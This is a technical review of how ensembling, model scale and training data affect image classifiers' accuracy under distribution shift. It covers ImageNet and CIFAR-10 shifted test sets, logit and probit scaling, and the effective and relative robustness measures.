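# Ensembling and accuracy under distribution shift in image classification

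## The two test accuracies, stress tests and ensembles

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "teapot" or "dragonfly". Ensembling means training several classifiers for the same task and averaging their predictions. The average usually labels more new photographs correctly than a typical member of the ensemble does. Blurring the photographs or adding simulated snow makes every member less accurate, but the average usually still beats the typical member. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that averaging neural networks from a pool of fifty improved accuracy on both ordinary and altered photographs, and they called the link between the two gains well known.

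The observation combines two easily confused claims, that ensembling helps under distribution shift (on test data that differ systematically from the training data) and that it helps there by more than an equal gain in ordinary accuracy would. Suppose a single network correctly labels 76% of ordinary photographs and 40% of blurred ones, and an ensemble reaches 78% and 43%. Ensembling has helped under shift. But if a larger single network also reaches 78% and 43%, the ensemble's three-point gain on blurred photographs is what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect, and ensembling has added no robustness beyond that.

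In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) accept that ensembles are more accurate than their own members under shift. Their central question is whether ensembles are also more accurate under shift than single networks with the same ordinary test accuracy. The answer matters to anyone choosing between training five networks and training one bigger one.

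### ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and the held-out test set

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of labelled photographs. ImageNet usually has 1,000 classes, some as similar as Norwich terriers and Norfolk terriers. Its training set has 1.28 million images (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020, *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*). Another 50,000 images are used for testing. They are officially called the "validation set", but *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) lists them as the standard test set, and Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, use the two terms interchangeably because most papers developed and tested their models on these images.

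CIFAR-10 is far smaller and takes less compute to work with. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) describes it as having ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) with 6,000 images each, all 32 by 32 pixels. The standard split has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

An image classifier assigns a probability to every class. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the most probable class is the correct one. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five most probable. The best ImageNet model that Recht and colleagues tested in 2019 had a top-1 accuracy of 83% and a top-5 accuracy of 96%. "Accuracy" without a qualifier means top-1.

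The test images play no part in training, which is why people call them held out. For a classifier *f* and a test set *S* of images *x* with correct labels *y*, the accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbb{1}[f(x)=y],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If nobody has fitted *f* to *S*, this share estimates how often *f* would be right on fresh images from the same source. The estimate has some noise in it. With 10,000 images, Recht and colleagues put the error at one percentage point or less either way, at 95% confidence. A comparison of two models on the same images is usually finer than that, since both share the luck of the draw.

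In-distribution accuracy is the share of test images a model classifies correctly when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. It is also called "iid" (for "independent and identically distributed") or "standard" accuracy. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the same share on a test set from a different distribution. Experiments on ensembling under shift mostly compare these two numbers across models.

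### Stress tests

Good in-distribution accuracy leaves a lot of a model's behaviour unchecked. D'Amour and colleagues use the term stress test for an evaluation that probes the unchecked part with inputs chosen for the purpose, and they distinguish three kinds:

- A stratified test splits an ordinary test set into groups and compares accuracy between them. D'Amour and colleagues did this with a classifier of skin conditions, grouping the photographs by the patient's skin type.
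- A shifted test measures average accuracy on data from a new distribution, such as noisy copies of the test images or photographs from a different source.
- A contrastive test works one example at a time. The tester alters an input in a way that should not matter and checks whether the output changes anyway.

Only shifted tests matter for the claims about ensembling, which concern average accuracy over a whole test set.

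Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the new test set consists of unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images specifically to test robustness. Synthetic shifts are convenient because researchers can define them exactly and apply them to any image. Natural shifts are closer to what a classifier encounters in use, but nobody can specify exactly what has changed. They also need careful labelling, because a wrong label in the new test set looks the same as a model error.

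### The shifted versions of ImageNet

**ImageNetV2** is a mild natural shift. Recht and colleagues repeated the procedure that had produced ImageNet's validation set. They took new photographs from Flickr, as the original had, kept to a similar range of upload dates, and had paid online workers check the images under the original instructions. Models scored roughly 11 to 14 points lower on the resulting 10,000 images than on the original validation set. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning on the old test set, because newer models, which had the most opportunity for such tuning, lost less accuracy than older ones. Djolonga and colleagues mention later work that attributes the drop to statistical bias in how the new images were collected.

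**ObjectNet** is a harsher natural shift. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with instructions that randomised the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. ImageNet, by contrast, tends to show a chair upright in a typical room. ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 classes, and Barbu and colleagues report a 40–45% drop in performance on the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet. For a fair comparison, Taori and colleagues compare a model's ObjectNet accuracy with its accuracy on ImageNet images from the same 113 classes. They also note a dispute over the quality of ObjectNet's labels, though a substantial drop remains after allowing for it.

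**ImageNet-A** also consists of unmodified photographs, but these were chosen to be difficult. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes and removed every picture that either of two ResNet-50 networks, 50-layer models often used as a baseline, classified correctly. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 images. The filter left 8,925, a second pass to vary the types of error left 1,452, and they picked 80 of these by hand. The finished set has 7,500 images. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, gets around 2% right. ImageNet-A is awkward for comparing models because the filtering itself produces ResNet-50's low score. Djolonga and colleagues also object that the set has a strong selection bias and is not neutral between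 models.

**ImageNet-C** is the main synthetic shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions. The types fall into four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
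| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The stress tests are meant to measure average performance under common kinds of image damage. They differ from work on adversarial examples, where an attacker searches for the small change to an image that most harms a particular classifier.

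Papers score ImageNet-C in different ways, so comparing their figures takes some care. For each of 15 corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average of these ratios is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50 scores 76.7%, which means its error is on average about three quarters of AlexNet's. Some other papers report plain accuracy over all the corruptions, while others, such as the one by D'Amour and colleagues, report accuracy on single corruptions at the highest severity.

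### The shifted versions of CIFAR-10

**CIFAR-10.1** is the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNetV2. CIFAR-10's pictures come from Tiny Images, a much larger collection sorted by keyword. In their 2018 study, Recht and colleagues identified the keywords behind each CIFAR-10 class and took about 2,000 unused pictures in the same proportions. The proportions mattered because the classes have odd contents, such as "airplane", where the most common keyword is "stealth bomber". The accuracy of common networks still fell from about 93% on CIFAR-10 to about 85% on CIFAR-10.1.

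**CINIC-10** has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018), in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, combined the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, only the ImageNet images are a distribution shift. They are noisier and less neatly cropped, and the deer class contains some cows and goats, so part of any drop in accuracy comes from wrong labels.

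**CIFAR-10-C** is the CIFAR-10 test set with ImageNet-C's types of corruption applied. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) counts 19 corruptions in it, compared with 15 in the standard ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the four extra types, one for each group, to allow further experiments.

### How to build and average a deep ensemble

The usual method for building a deep ensemble comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. It trains several copies of one network architecture, five by default, on the same training set. Each copy starts from different random weights and receives the training images in a different random order. The copies train separately and can do so in parallel. In practice, researchers change only the random seed, the number that fixes these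 random choices, from one copy to the next.

The random start and data ordering can make members different enough to be worth averaging, because training a neural network has many possible end points of similar quality, and these two factors affect which one a run reaches. Older ensemble methods made members differ by training each on its own random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse, and pointed out that such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples.

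Abe and colleagues call an ensemble homogeneous if its members share an architecture and training procedure, and heterogeneous if they do not. Either way, the usual prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities. With *M* members, where *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the list of class probabilities that member *i* gives for image *x*, the ensemble's prediction is

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x).$$

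Here is a made-up case with three members, three classes and a picture of a cat:

| | cat | dog | fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Member 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Member 3 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

Member 3 alone would answer "dog", but the average answers "cat" because the other two members do not make the same mistake. If a copy of Member 3 replaced Member 2, the average would become "dog", by 0.50 to 0.40, so averaging can also override a member's correct answer. How much an ensemble gains therefore depends on its diversity, which is how much its members' predictions differ on the same input.

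Some researchers instead average the logits, the raw scores that a function called softmax turns into probabilities. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) shows that this picks the same top class as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. A single very confident member then counts for much more than it does when the probabilities are averaged. Suppose there are only two classes, and three members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001. Averaging the probabilities gives "cat" 0.60, so the ensemble chooses it, but averaging the logits gives "cat" a probability of 0.30, so the ensemble chooses the other class.

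Whether it is better to average logits or probabilities seems to depend on the task. *HEDGE* (2026), on a detector of AI-generated images, favors logits, arguing that softmax can hide disagreement by squeezing large differences in score into probabilities near 0 or 1. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), which combines audio and video models, averaging logits gave the highest accuracy on one dataset at every ensemble size from two to eight. Abe and colleagues average probabilities, which they say is far more common in the literature.

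Averaging the members' weights is different from averaging their predictions. It merges the members into one network, which takes only as much compute to run as a single member. The merged network's prediction is generally not the average of the members' predictions. If the members started from unrelated random weights, the merged network is usually a poor classifier, because the same feature can be in a different part of each member. A deep ensemble keeps all its members and runs each one on every image.

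### Logit and probit scaling

To compare the two accuracies, researchers plot each model as a dot, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical one. The dots often fall close to a line, but plain percentages make a straight line impossible over the full range. For CIFAR-10 and its 2019 replication, Recht and colleagues fitted the line

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%.

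The linear fit between the two test accuracies describes the tested models well, all of which scored above 80% on the original test set. But for a classifier that guesses at random among the ten classes, and so gets 10% right, the fit predicts an accuracy of −56% on the new test set.

The remedy is to stretch both axes near 0 and 100%. The logit of an accuracy *p* is

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

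the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. (The raw scores inside a network share the name, but here the transformation applies to a model's accuracy over a whole test set.) At 50% there is one right answer for each wrong one, and at 60% there are 1.5. At 90% there are nine, and multiplying nine by the same 1.5 gives 13.5, which is an accuracy of about 93%. So a rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 90% to 93% are equal steps on the logit scale, about 0.41 each.

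Probit scaling does nearly the same thing with the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the S-shaped curve that gives the area under the bell curve up to each point. On the probit scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is the same size as a rise from 90% to just under 94%. Taori and colleagues use logit axes. Miller and colleagues use probit axes and report that either scaling makes the linear trends in their data substantially more precise.

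Because of the stretching, a one-point gain from ensembling moves a dot about four times as far at 95%, where good CIFAR-10 networks sit, as at 76%, which is typical of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Ensembling helps under shift if the ensemble's dot lies higher than its members' dots. It helps by more than the ensemble's ordinary accuracy predicts only if the dot lies above the line through the single models. Taori and colleagues call the accuracy beyond that line effective robustness.

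## Standard and shifted accuracy in 204 ImageNet models (Taori and colleagues, 2020)

We can only ask whether an ensemble lies above the line through single models if the standard and shifted accuracies of single models form a line. The main evidence that they do on ImageNet is a survey by Taori and colleagues, who tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions, making about a billion predictions. They found that a model's standard accuracy predicts its accuracy on new, unmodified photographs very well, and that most methods for making models robust don't change this relationship.

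### The line in the 2019 replication

Recht and colleagues had seen the line a year earlier on their rebuilt test sets. Accuracy fell, but the ranking of the models barely moved. AlexNet came 64th on both the old and the new ImageNet test set, ResNet-152 came 21st on both, and the best model on the old set came third on the new one. The line they fitted for ImageNet, in plain percentages, was

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%.

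Because the slope is above 1, better models lose slightly less accuracy. The formula gives 66.7% for ResNet-152, which scored 67.0%. It is less accurate at the bottom of the range, where it gives 18.8% for an older, non-neural classifier that scored 24.1%. A line fitted better on probit axes, over the whole range from 21% to 83%.

Recht and colleagues also sketched a toy model of how such a line could arise. Every image has a difficulty *d*, every classifier has a skill *s*, and the chance that the classifier gets the image right is Φ(*s* − *d*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Now Φ(*s* − *d*) is the chance that a standard normal random number *Z* falls below *s* − *d*, which is the same as the chance that *Z* + *d* falls below *s*. Over the whole test set, *Z* + *d* is normal with mean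 μ and variance σ² + 1, so the classifier's accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

The probit transformation undoes Φ and leaves a linear function of *s*. Two test sets give two linear functions of the same *s*, and eliminating *s* gives a straight line between the two accuracies:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + v,\qquad u=\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}},\qquad v=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}.$$

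Suppose both test sets have σ = 1 and the new images are harder by half a unit. Then *u* is 1 and *v* is about −0.35. A model at 76% falls to 64%, and one at 90% falls to 82%. The line follows from the assumption that a single number sums up a classifier. If that were also true of ensembles, averaging could raise their skill but could not lift them above the line. Recht and colleagues stress that the toy model is an illustration and should not be taken as the true explanation.

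It is less clear why the new ImageNet images are harder. To match the old test set, Recht and colleagues used each image's selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agreed that the image shows its label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, point out that this share is a noisy estimate when only about ten workers see an image. The pool of new candidates probably held more images with doubtful labels than ImageNet did, so a candidate with a high measured frequency was more likely to have scored high by chance than an ImageNet image with the same frequency. They showed each image to 40 workers and found average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for the bias, they estimate that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remain unexplained.

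This affects how far the line runs below *y* = *x*, the diagonal on which a model would score equally on both test sets, but it doesn't seem to affect whether the results form a line. Recht and colleagues had built two other versions of the new test set that required more agreement among the workers. Models lost about 3 points on one and gained about 2 on the other, and the results still lay close to a straight line on both.

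### The models and test conditions

Taori and colleagues mostly collected models that other researchers had already trained and published. They sorted them into three groups:

- Standard models are networks trained on the usual ImageNet training set without special attention to robustness. They range from AlexNet to the EfficientNet family of 2019.
- Models with a robustness intervention include networks trained on images that an attacker has altered (adversarial training), networks trained on deliberately distorted images, and networks with a modified architecture.
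- Models trained on more data have seen far more images than the standard training set holds, in some cases a billion photographs from Instagram.

The main text gives the group sizes as 78, 86 and 30, which add up to 194. The appendix lists every model by group and has 88 standard models instead of 78, which brings the total to 204. Eight of the 88 are networks trained on only part of ImageNet for a side experiment. The figure of 78 may exclude these eight and two others, or it may be left over from an earlier count. The first version of the paper covered 196 models and 211 test conditions.

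No model on the list is an ensemble of separately trained networks. The closest are nine ResNet-50s that use randomised smoothing, in which one network classifies many noisy copies of an image and the most frequent answer becomes the prediction. The line therefore describes only single networks. A later study by Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with it.

Corruptions such as blur and noise make up most of the 213 conditions. There are 38 variants, most at five severities. Many corruptions appear twice, once as saved files and once computed during evaluation, because the JPEG compression of saved files can itself change a model's accuracy. The other synthetic conditions are adversarial attacks and a version of ImageNet repainted in the style of artworks.

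There are only seven natural shifts. Four are new image sets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, and two sets of single video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust (from YouTube). Two more use the same videos to test whether a model's answer stays correct from one frame to the next. The last is ImageNet-A.

### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues explain their measure with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on the shifted one, while Model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is one point more accurate under shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with five for Model A. They want a measure on which Model A counts as more robust.

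Such a measure needs an expectation to compare with. Taori and colleagues write β(*x*) for the shifted accuracy that one would expect of a model with ordinary accuracy *x*. The effective robustness of a model *f* is the difference between its actual and its expected accuracy under shift:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

To find β, they convert the accuracies to logits, fit a straight line and convert back. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the result out as

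$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x)) = w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b,$$

where *w* is the slope and *b* the offset of the line. Only the standard models enter the fit. If the other two groups helped to set the line, any robustness they had would pull it towards them and make them look less exceptional.

Here is an invented line with *w* = 1 and *b* = −ln 2. Subtracting ln 2 from a logit halves the ratio of right to wrong answers, so the predictions are easy to work out by hand:

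| Ordinary accuracy | Right answers per wrong one | Same ratio under shift | Expected shifted accuracy | Drop in points | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 42.9% | 17.1 | 71% |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 66.7% | 13.3 | 83% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 | 81.8% | 8.2 | 91% |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 | 90.5% | 4.5 | 95% |

With this line, Model A has an effective robustness of 75 − 66.7 = +8.3 points and Model B has 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points. Model B is less accurate under shift than a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy would be.

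Every model in the table lies exactly on the line, so its effective robustness is zero. But as ordinary accuracy rises, the drop shrinks from 17 points to less than 5, and the share of accuracy kept grows from 71% to 95%. Researchers use both figures to measure robustness, and both favour models that are just more accurate. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, use the drop, and say that it can compare two models only if their ordinary accuracies are similar. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses "effective robustness" to mean the share kept, and notes that this departs from the original definition.

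A high ρ doesn't make a model useful. An intervention can raise ρ by lowering ordinary accuracy a lot and shifted accuracy a little. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares the model *f*′ that has the intervention with the same model *f* without it:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

A training method might turn a standard model on the invented line, with 80% standard accuracy and 66.7% shifted accuracy, into a model with 70% and 62%. The line predicts 53.8% shifted accuracy for a model with 70% standard accuracy, so ρ is +8.2 points. But τ is −4.7 points, so the original model is the better choice for accuracy under shift. Taori and colleagues ask for both ρ and τ to be positive.

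For ensembling, *f* is one member and *f*′ is the ensemble. Ensembling helps under shift if τ is positive. The stronger claim, that it helps by more than the gain in standard accuracy predicts, also requires the ensemble to have a higher ρ than single networks.

### How closely standard models follow the line

The r² of a linear fit is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. For the standard models, it rounds to 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and is 0.95 on both ObjectNet and the ImageNet-Vid-Robust frames, but 0.83 on the YTBB-Robust frames. Taori and colleagues attribute the looser fit on YTBB-Robust mainly to its categories, which don't match ImageNet's well. The video sets are also small, with 2,530 images in YTBB-Robust and 1,109 in ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

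According to the change log of the survey's public code, *imagenet testbed*, the team corrected two errors in 2021, after the fits were published. Ordinary accuracy on ObjectNet's classes had been about one point too low, and some models had erratic accuracies on YTBB-Robust. An offset of about one point for every model would hardly affect how well a line fits, so the ObjectNet result is probably safe. The YTBB-Robust fit was already the weakest of the four.

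These are results for a selection of the models:

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | ρ on ImageNetV2 | Mean accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | standard | 56.5% | −0.3 | 21.6% |
| ResNet-50 | standard | 76.1% | −0.8 | 41.6% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | standard | 83.1% | +0.2 | 60.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | distorted training images | 75.8% | −0.1 | 58.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | +2.1 | 47.3% |
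| ResNet-101 | 300 million Google images | 79.2% | −0.2 | 53.5% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 84.2% | +1.5 | 63.2% |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 300 million Google images | 88.3% | +1.1 | – |

EfficientNet-B5 came seven years after AlexNet and is 27 points more accurate on the standard test set, but the two models' effective robustness differs by half a point. A better architecture raises standard and shifted accuracy together, along the line that relates them. Taori and colleagues criticize many earlier papers for presenting a higher score on a shifted test set as a gain in robustness when the model had become more accurate everywhere. The same objection could apply to the gains from averaging that D'Amour and colleagues observed.

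The line stays well below the diagonal. In the 2019 replication, the best ImageNet model scored 83% on the old test set and 72% on the new one. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on both. They therefore treat the diagonal as the goal for a robust model, but none of their 204 models comes close to it.

### Models that leave the line

Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, those above the line are mainly the ones trained on much more data. Their advantage on ImageNetV2 is small, at 1.1 to 2.1 points. EfficientNet-L2, for example, drops 7.5 points where the line predicts 8.6. More data also doesn't reliably put a model above the line, since the ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images lies slightly below it (ρ = −0.23).

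Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on a half, a quarter and so on down to 1/32 of the ImageNet training images. In another experiment, they kept only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes and tested all the models on the same 125. Accuracy changed a great deal, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. They offer two possible reasons why larger datasets sometimes improve effective robustness when larger samples of ImageNet do not. A random sample of ImageNet has the same kinds of pictures as the whole, whereas a new source may add variety. Alternatively, extra data may help only once a dataset is large enough for ordinary accuracy to be nearly saturated, and none of the samples was that large.

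Comparisons between models with different training data can also mislead. Shi and colleagues found that a model tends to look effectively robust when the ordinary test set doesn't match its training data, because its ordinary accuracy is then low for its general ability and β predicts a low shifted accuracy as well. For models trained on 15 million captioned photographs from another collection, the average ρ over four shifts fell from 2.6 to 0.8 points when Shi and colleagues predicted shifted accuracy from two ordinary test sets, one for each source of training data. This problem doesn't arise for an ensemble whose members all trained on ImageNet.

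Adversarially trained models are exceptional in a different way. In the frame-to-frame video tests, a model gets a clip right only if it correctly labels a chosen frame and up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained models answer more consistently across frames, so they do much better than their accuracy on the chosen frames alone would predict, with an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But adversarial training also greatly lowers ordinary accuracy (one such ResNet-50 gets 62.4% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the plain version). For ResNet-50s, the average τ is −8.5 and −0.7 points on the two tests, which means the plain network still gets more clips right on average.

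On ImageNet-A, the plot bends sharply at the accuracy of a ResNet-50, the type of network that Hendrycks and colleagues used to filter the images. Below the bend, models score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Above it, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues treat the bend as an artefact of the filtering and fit β separately on each side. The steep slope could easily mislead someone testing an ensemble, because above the bend an ensemble that gains two points on ImageNet would also gain 16 or more on ImageNet-A without any effective robustness.

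### The weak link between synthetic and natural robustness

Training a model to resist synthetic shifts can make it much more robust to them. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort the training images in varied ways, has an effective robustness of 14.2 points on the ImageNet-C corruptions but none on ImageNetV2.

Taori and colleagues correlated the effective robustness of all the non-standard models on ImageNetV2 with their robustness to synthetic shifts. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. For corruptions, it was −0.01 on ObjectNet but higher on the single video frames (0.61 and 0.52). So if an ensemble beat the line on ImageNet-C, that would be only weak evidence that it would do so on newly collected photographs.

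Robustness to some individual corruptions predicts natural robustness better than average robustness across all of them. Robustness to changes in brightness, for instance, has a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But training on brightened images doesn't help on ImageNetV2, where the network that Taori and colleagues trained this way has a ρ of −0.28. Similarly, a network trained on images with altered colour saturation loses only 1 point when the test images are altered in the same way, compared with 12 for a normally trained network. But on the frame-to-frame video test it loses 18 points, compared with 19 for the normal network.

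Gu and colleagues had earlier found correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under changes of colour. In their larger survey, Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5. They think ordinary accuracy explains much of the difference. More accurate models do better on both videos and recoloured images, so the two scores rise together even if neither kind of robustness causes the other. Differences in how the two teams prepared the video data may also contribute.

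Methods designed for synthetic changes help on a few natural shifts. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images has a ρ of 5.4 points and a τ of 6.3 on the single frames of YTBB-Robust, though such gains don't carry over consistently to the other natural shifts. Effective robustness is higher on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Models trained with DeepAugment and AugMix have a ρ of 10 to 11 points there, and one adversarially trained network has a ρ of 22.7 and a τ of 5.7. Across all the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNet-R has a correlation of only 0.35 with robustness to corruptions, but this rises to 0.76 when adversarially trained models are excluded. Taori and colleagues leave open why adversarial training should help with renditions.

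Laugros and colleagues argue that the choice of corruptions in a benchmark affects how well it predicts accuracy drops on natural shifts. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, such that training against one corruption tends to help with others in its category, and assembled thousands of small benchmarks from them. They then measured how well each benchmark predicted the drops of 21 networks. The average correlation with the drop on ObjectNet was 0.70 for benchmarks with six corruptions from two categories, 0.76 for those with one corruption from each of the six categories, and 0.80 for those with three from each.

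These correlations look far stronger than those of Taori and colleagues, but they concern the raw drop in accuracy, which the line already ties to ordinary accuracy. The networks are probably not similar enough in ordinary accuracy for a fair comparison, although Laugros and colleagues consider them so. They range from a ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram photographs, which are 14 points apart on ImageNet in the survey by Taori and colleagues. The correlations still suggest that a varied set of corruptions is a better guide than a narrow one, but they don't show that any set can predict which models will rise above the line.

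## Larger models and larger training sets (Djolonga and colleagues, 2020)

Training a larger network on more images, like ensembling, is a way to use more compute on a classifier, and it raises the same question of whether accuracy under shift improves by more than the gain in ordinary accuracy predicts. Djolonga and colleagues write that scale helps "disproportionately" under shift and only marginally on ImageNet, although D'Amour and colleagues cite them, among others, for the view that the two gains align closely.

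### The survey of 39 models

Djolonga and colleagues tested 39 classifiers from 12 groups on 23 robustness metrics, mostly accuracies on shifted versions of ImageNet. The groups differ in architecture, training data and whether the network first learned from unlabelled images. The largest model has about 900 million parameters.

Djolonga and colleagues first checked whether the robustness metrics add information about a model beyond its ImageNet accuracy. They trained a simple classifier to predict a model's group from its ImageNet accuracy alone, then added one or two robustness metrics. Most metrics barely improved the predictions. The most useful pair was ObjectNet and YouTube-BB, the source of one of the video test sets, while metrics built from ImageNet's own images helped least. The test is limited because each group had about three models, and because a metric could matter in practice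 without distinguishing between groups.

They also predicted each metric from ImageNet accuracy and examined the residuals. These varied along roughly one dimension, so a model that did better than predicted on one shift tended to do so on others. Taori and colleagues found a much weaker link between robustness to synthetic shifts and robustness to natural ones. The choice of models may explain the difference, since the Taori survey includes many networks trained to resist one kind of image corruption.

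The 19 transfer tasks measure how well a network adapts to a new problem. For each task, Djolonga and colleagues fine-tuned the network (continued its training) on 1,000 labelled examples. Some tasks resemble ImageNet, some use medical or satellite images, and some require counting objects or judging distances. Mean robustness correlated with mean transfer performance at 0.73, but ImageNet accuracy predicted transfer at least as well. When they subtracted ImageNet accuracy from mean robustness, the correlation fell to 0.12. The subtraction is cruder than effective robustness, because the gap between the two accuracies changes along the linear trend. Still, the drop suggests that robustness and transfer are correlated mainly because models with higher ImageNet accuracy do better at both.

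### The scaling experiment

The models in the survey differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't separate the effects of model size and training data. Djolonga and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and three times as wide, under controlled conditions. They first trained both on subsets of ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. They used every combination of five subset sizes (1.28 million to 13 million images) and five training durations (112,000 to 1.12 million steps of 1,024 images each). They then fine-tuned each network on ordinary ImageNet so that it used the usual 1,000 labels.

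Training the larger network, a ResNet-101x3, on the largest dataset for the longest time cut errors under shift by 20 to 30% compared with training it on the smallest dataset for the shortest time. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the ResNet-101x3 cut them by 5 to 20%, depending on the dataset and training duration. Both gains were smallest on the YouTube-BB images. These reductions are relative, so a 25% cut lowers a 60% error rate by 15 percentage points but a 20% error rate by only 5.

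The 20 to 30% figure combines more data with longer training. More data helped at every fixed training duration, but longer training didn't always help. With fewer than the full 13 million images, training for 1.12 million steps gave lower accuracy than training for 457,000, probably because of overfitting. Training for 1.12 million steps goes through each image about 900 times if there are 1.28 million images, but about 90 times if there are 13 million. Long training could also eliminate the larger network's advantage. The problem was much milder with images from JFT, an internal Google collection, where the longest training often still helped with only 1 or 5 million images.

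### Object position, size and rotation in SI-Score

To see what the larger networks do better, Djolonga and colleagues built SI-Score, a set of 611,608 synthetic images. They cut 614 objects from 62 classes out of photographs and pasted them onto 867 nature backgrounds. This let them change one property at a time:

| Property | What varies | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Size | the object covers 1% to 100% of the image, in steps of 1% | 92,884 |
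| Position | the object's centre moves over a grid of 441 points | 479,184 |
| Rotation | the object turns in steps of 20 degrees, at four sizes | 39,540 |

For each object position, Djolonga and colleagues divided a network's accuracy by its accuracy at the positions where it did best. With more training data, this ratio rose most near the edges of the image, so accuracy became more even across positions. Accuracy also became more even across rotations and sizes, with the largest gains for small objects that cover 10 to 20% of the image. For position and rotation, extra data had a stronger effect in the larger network.

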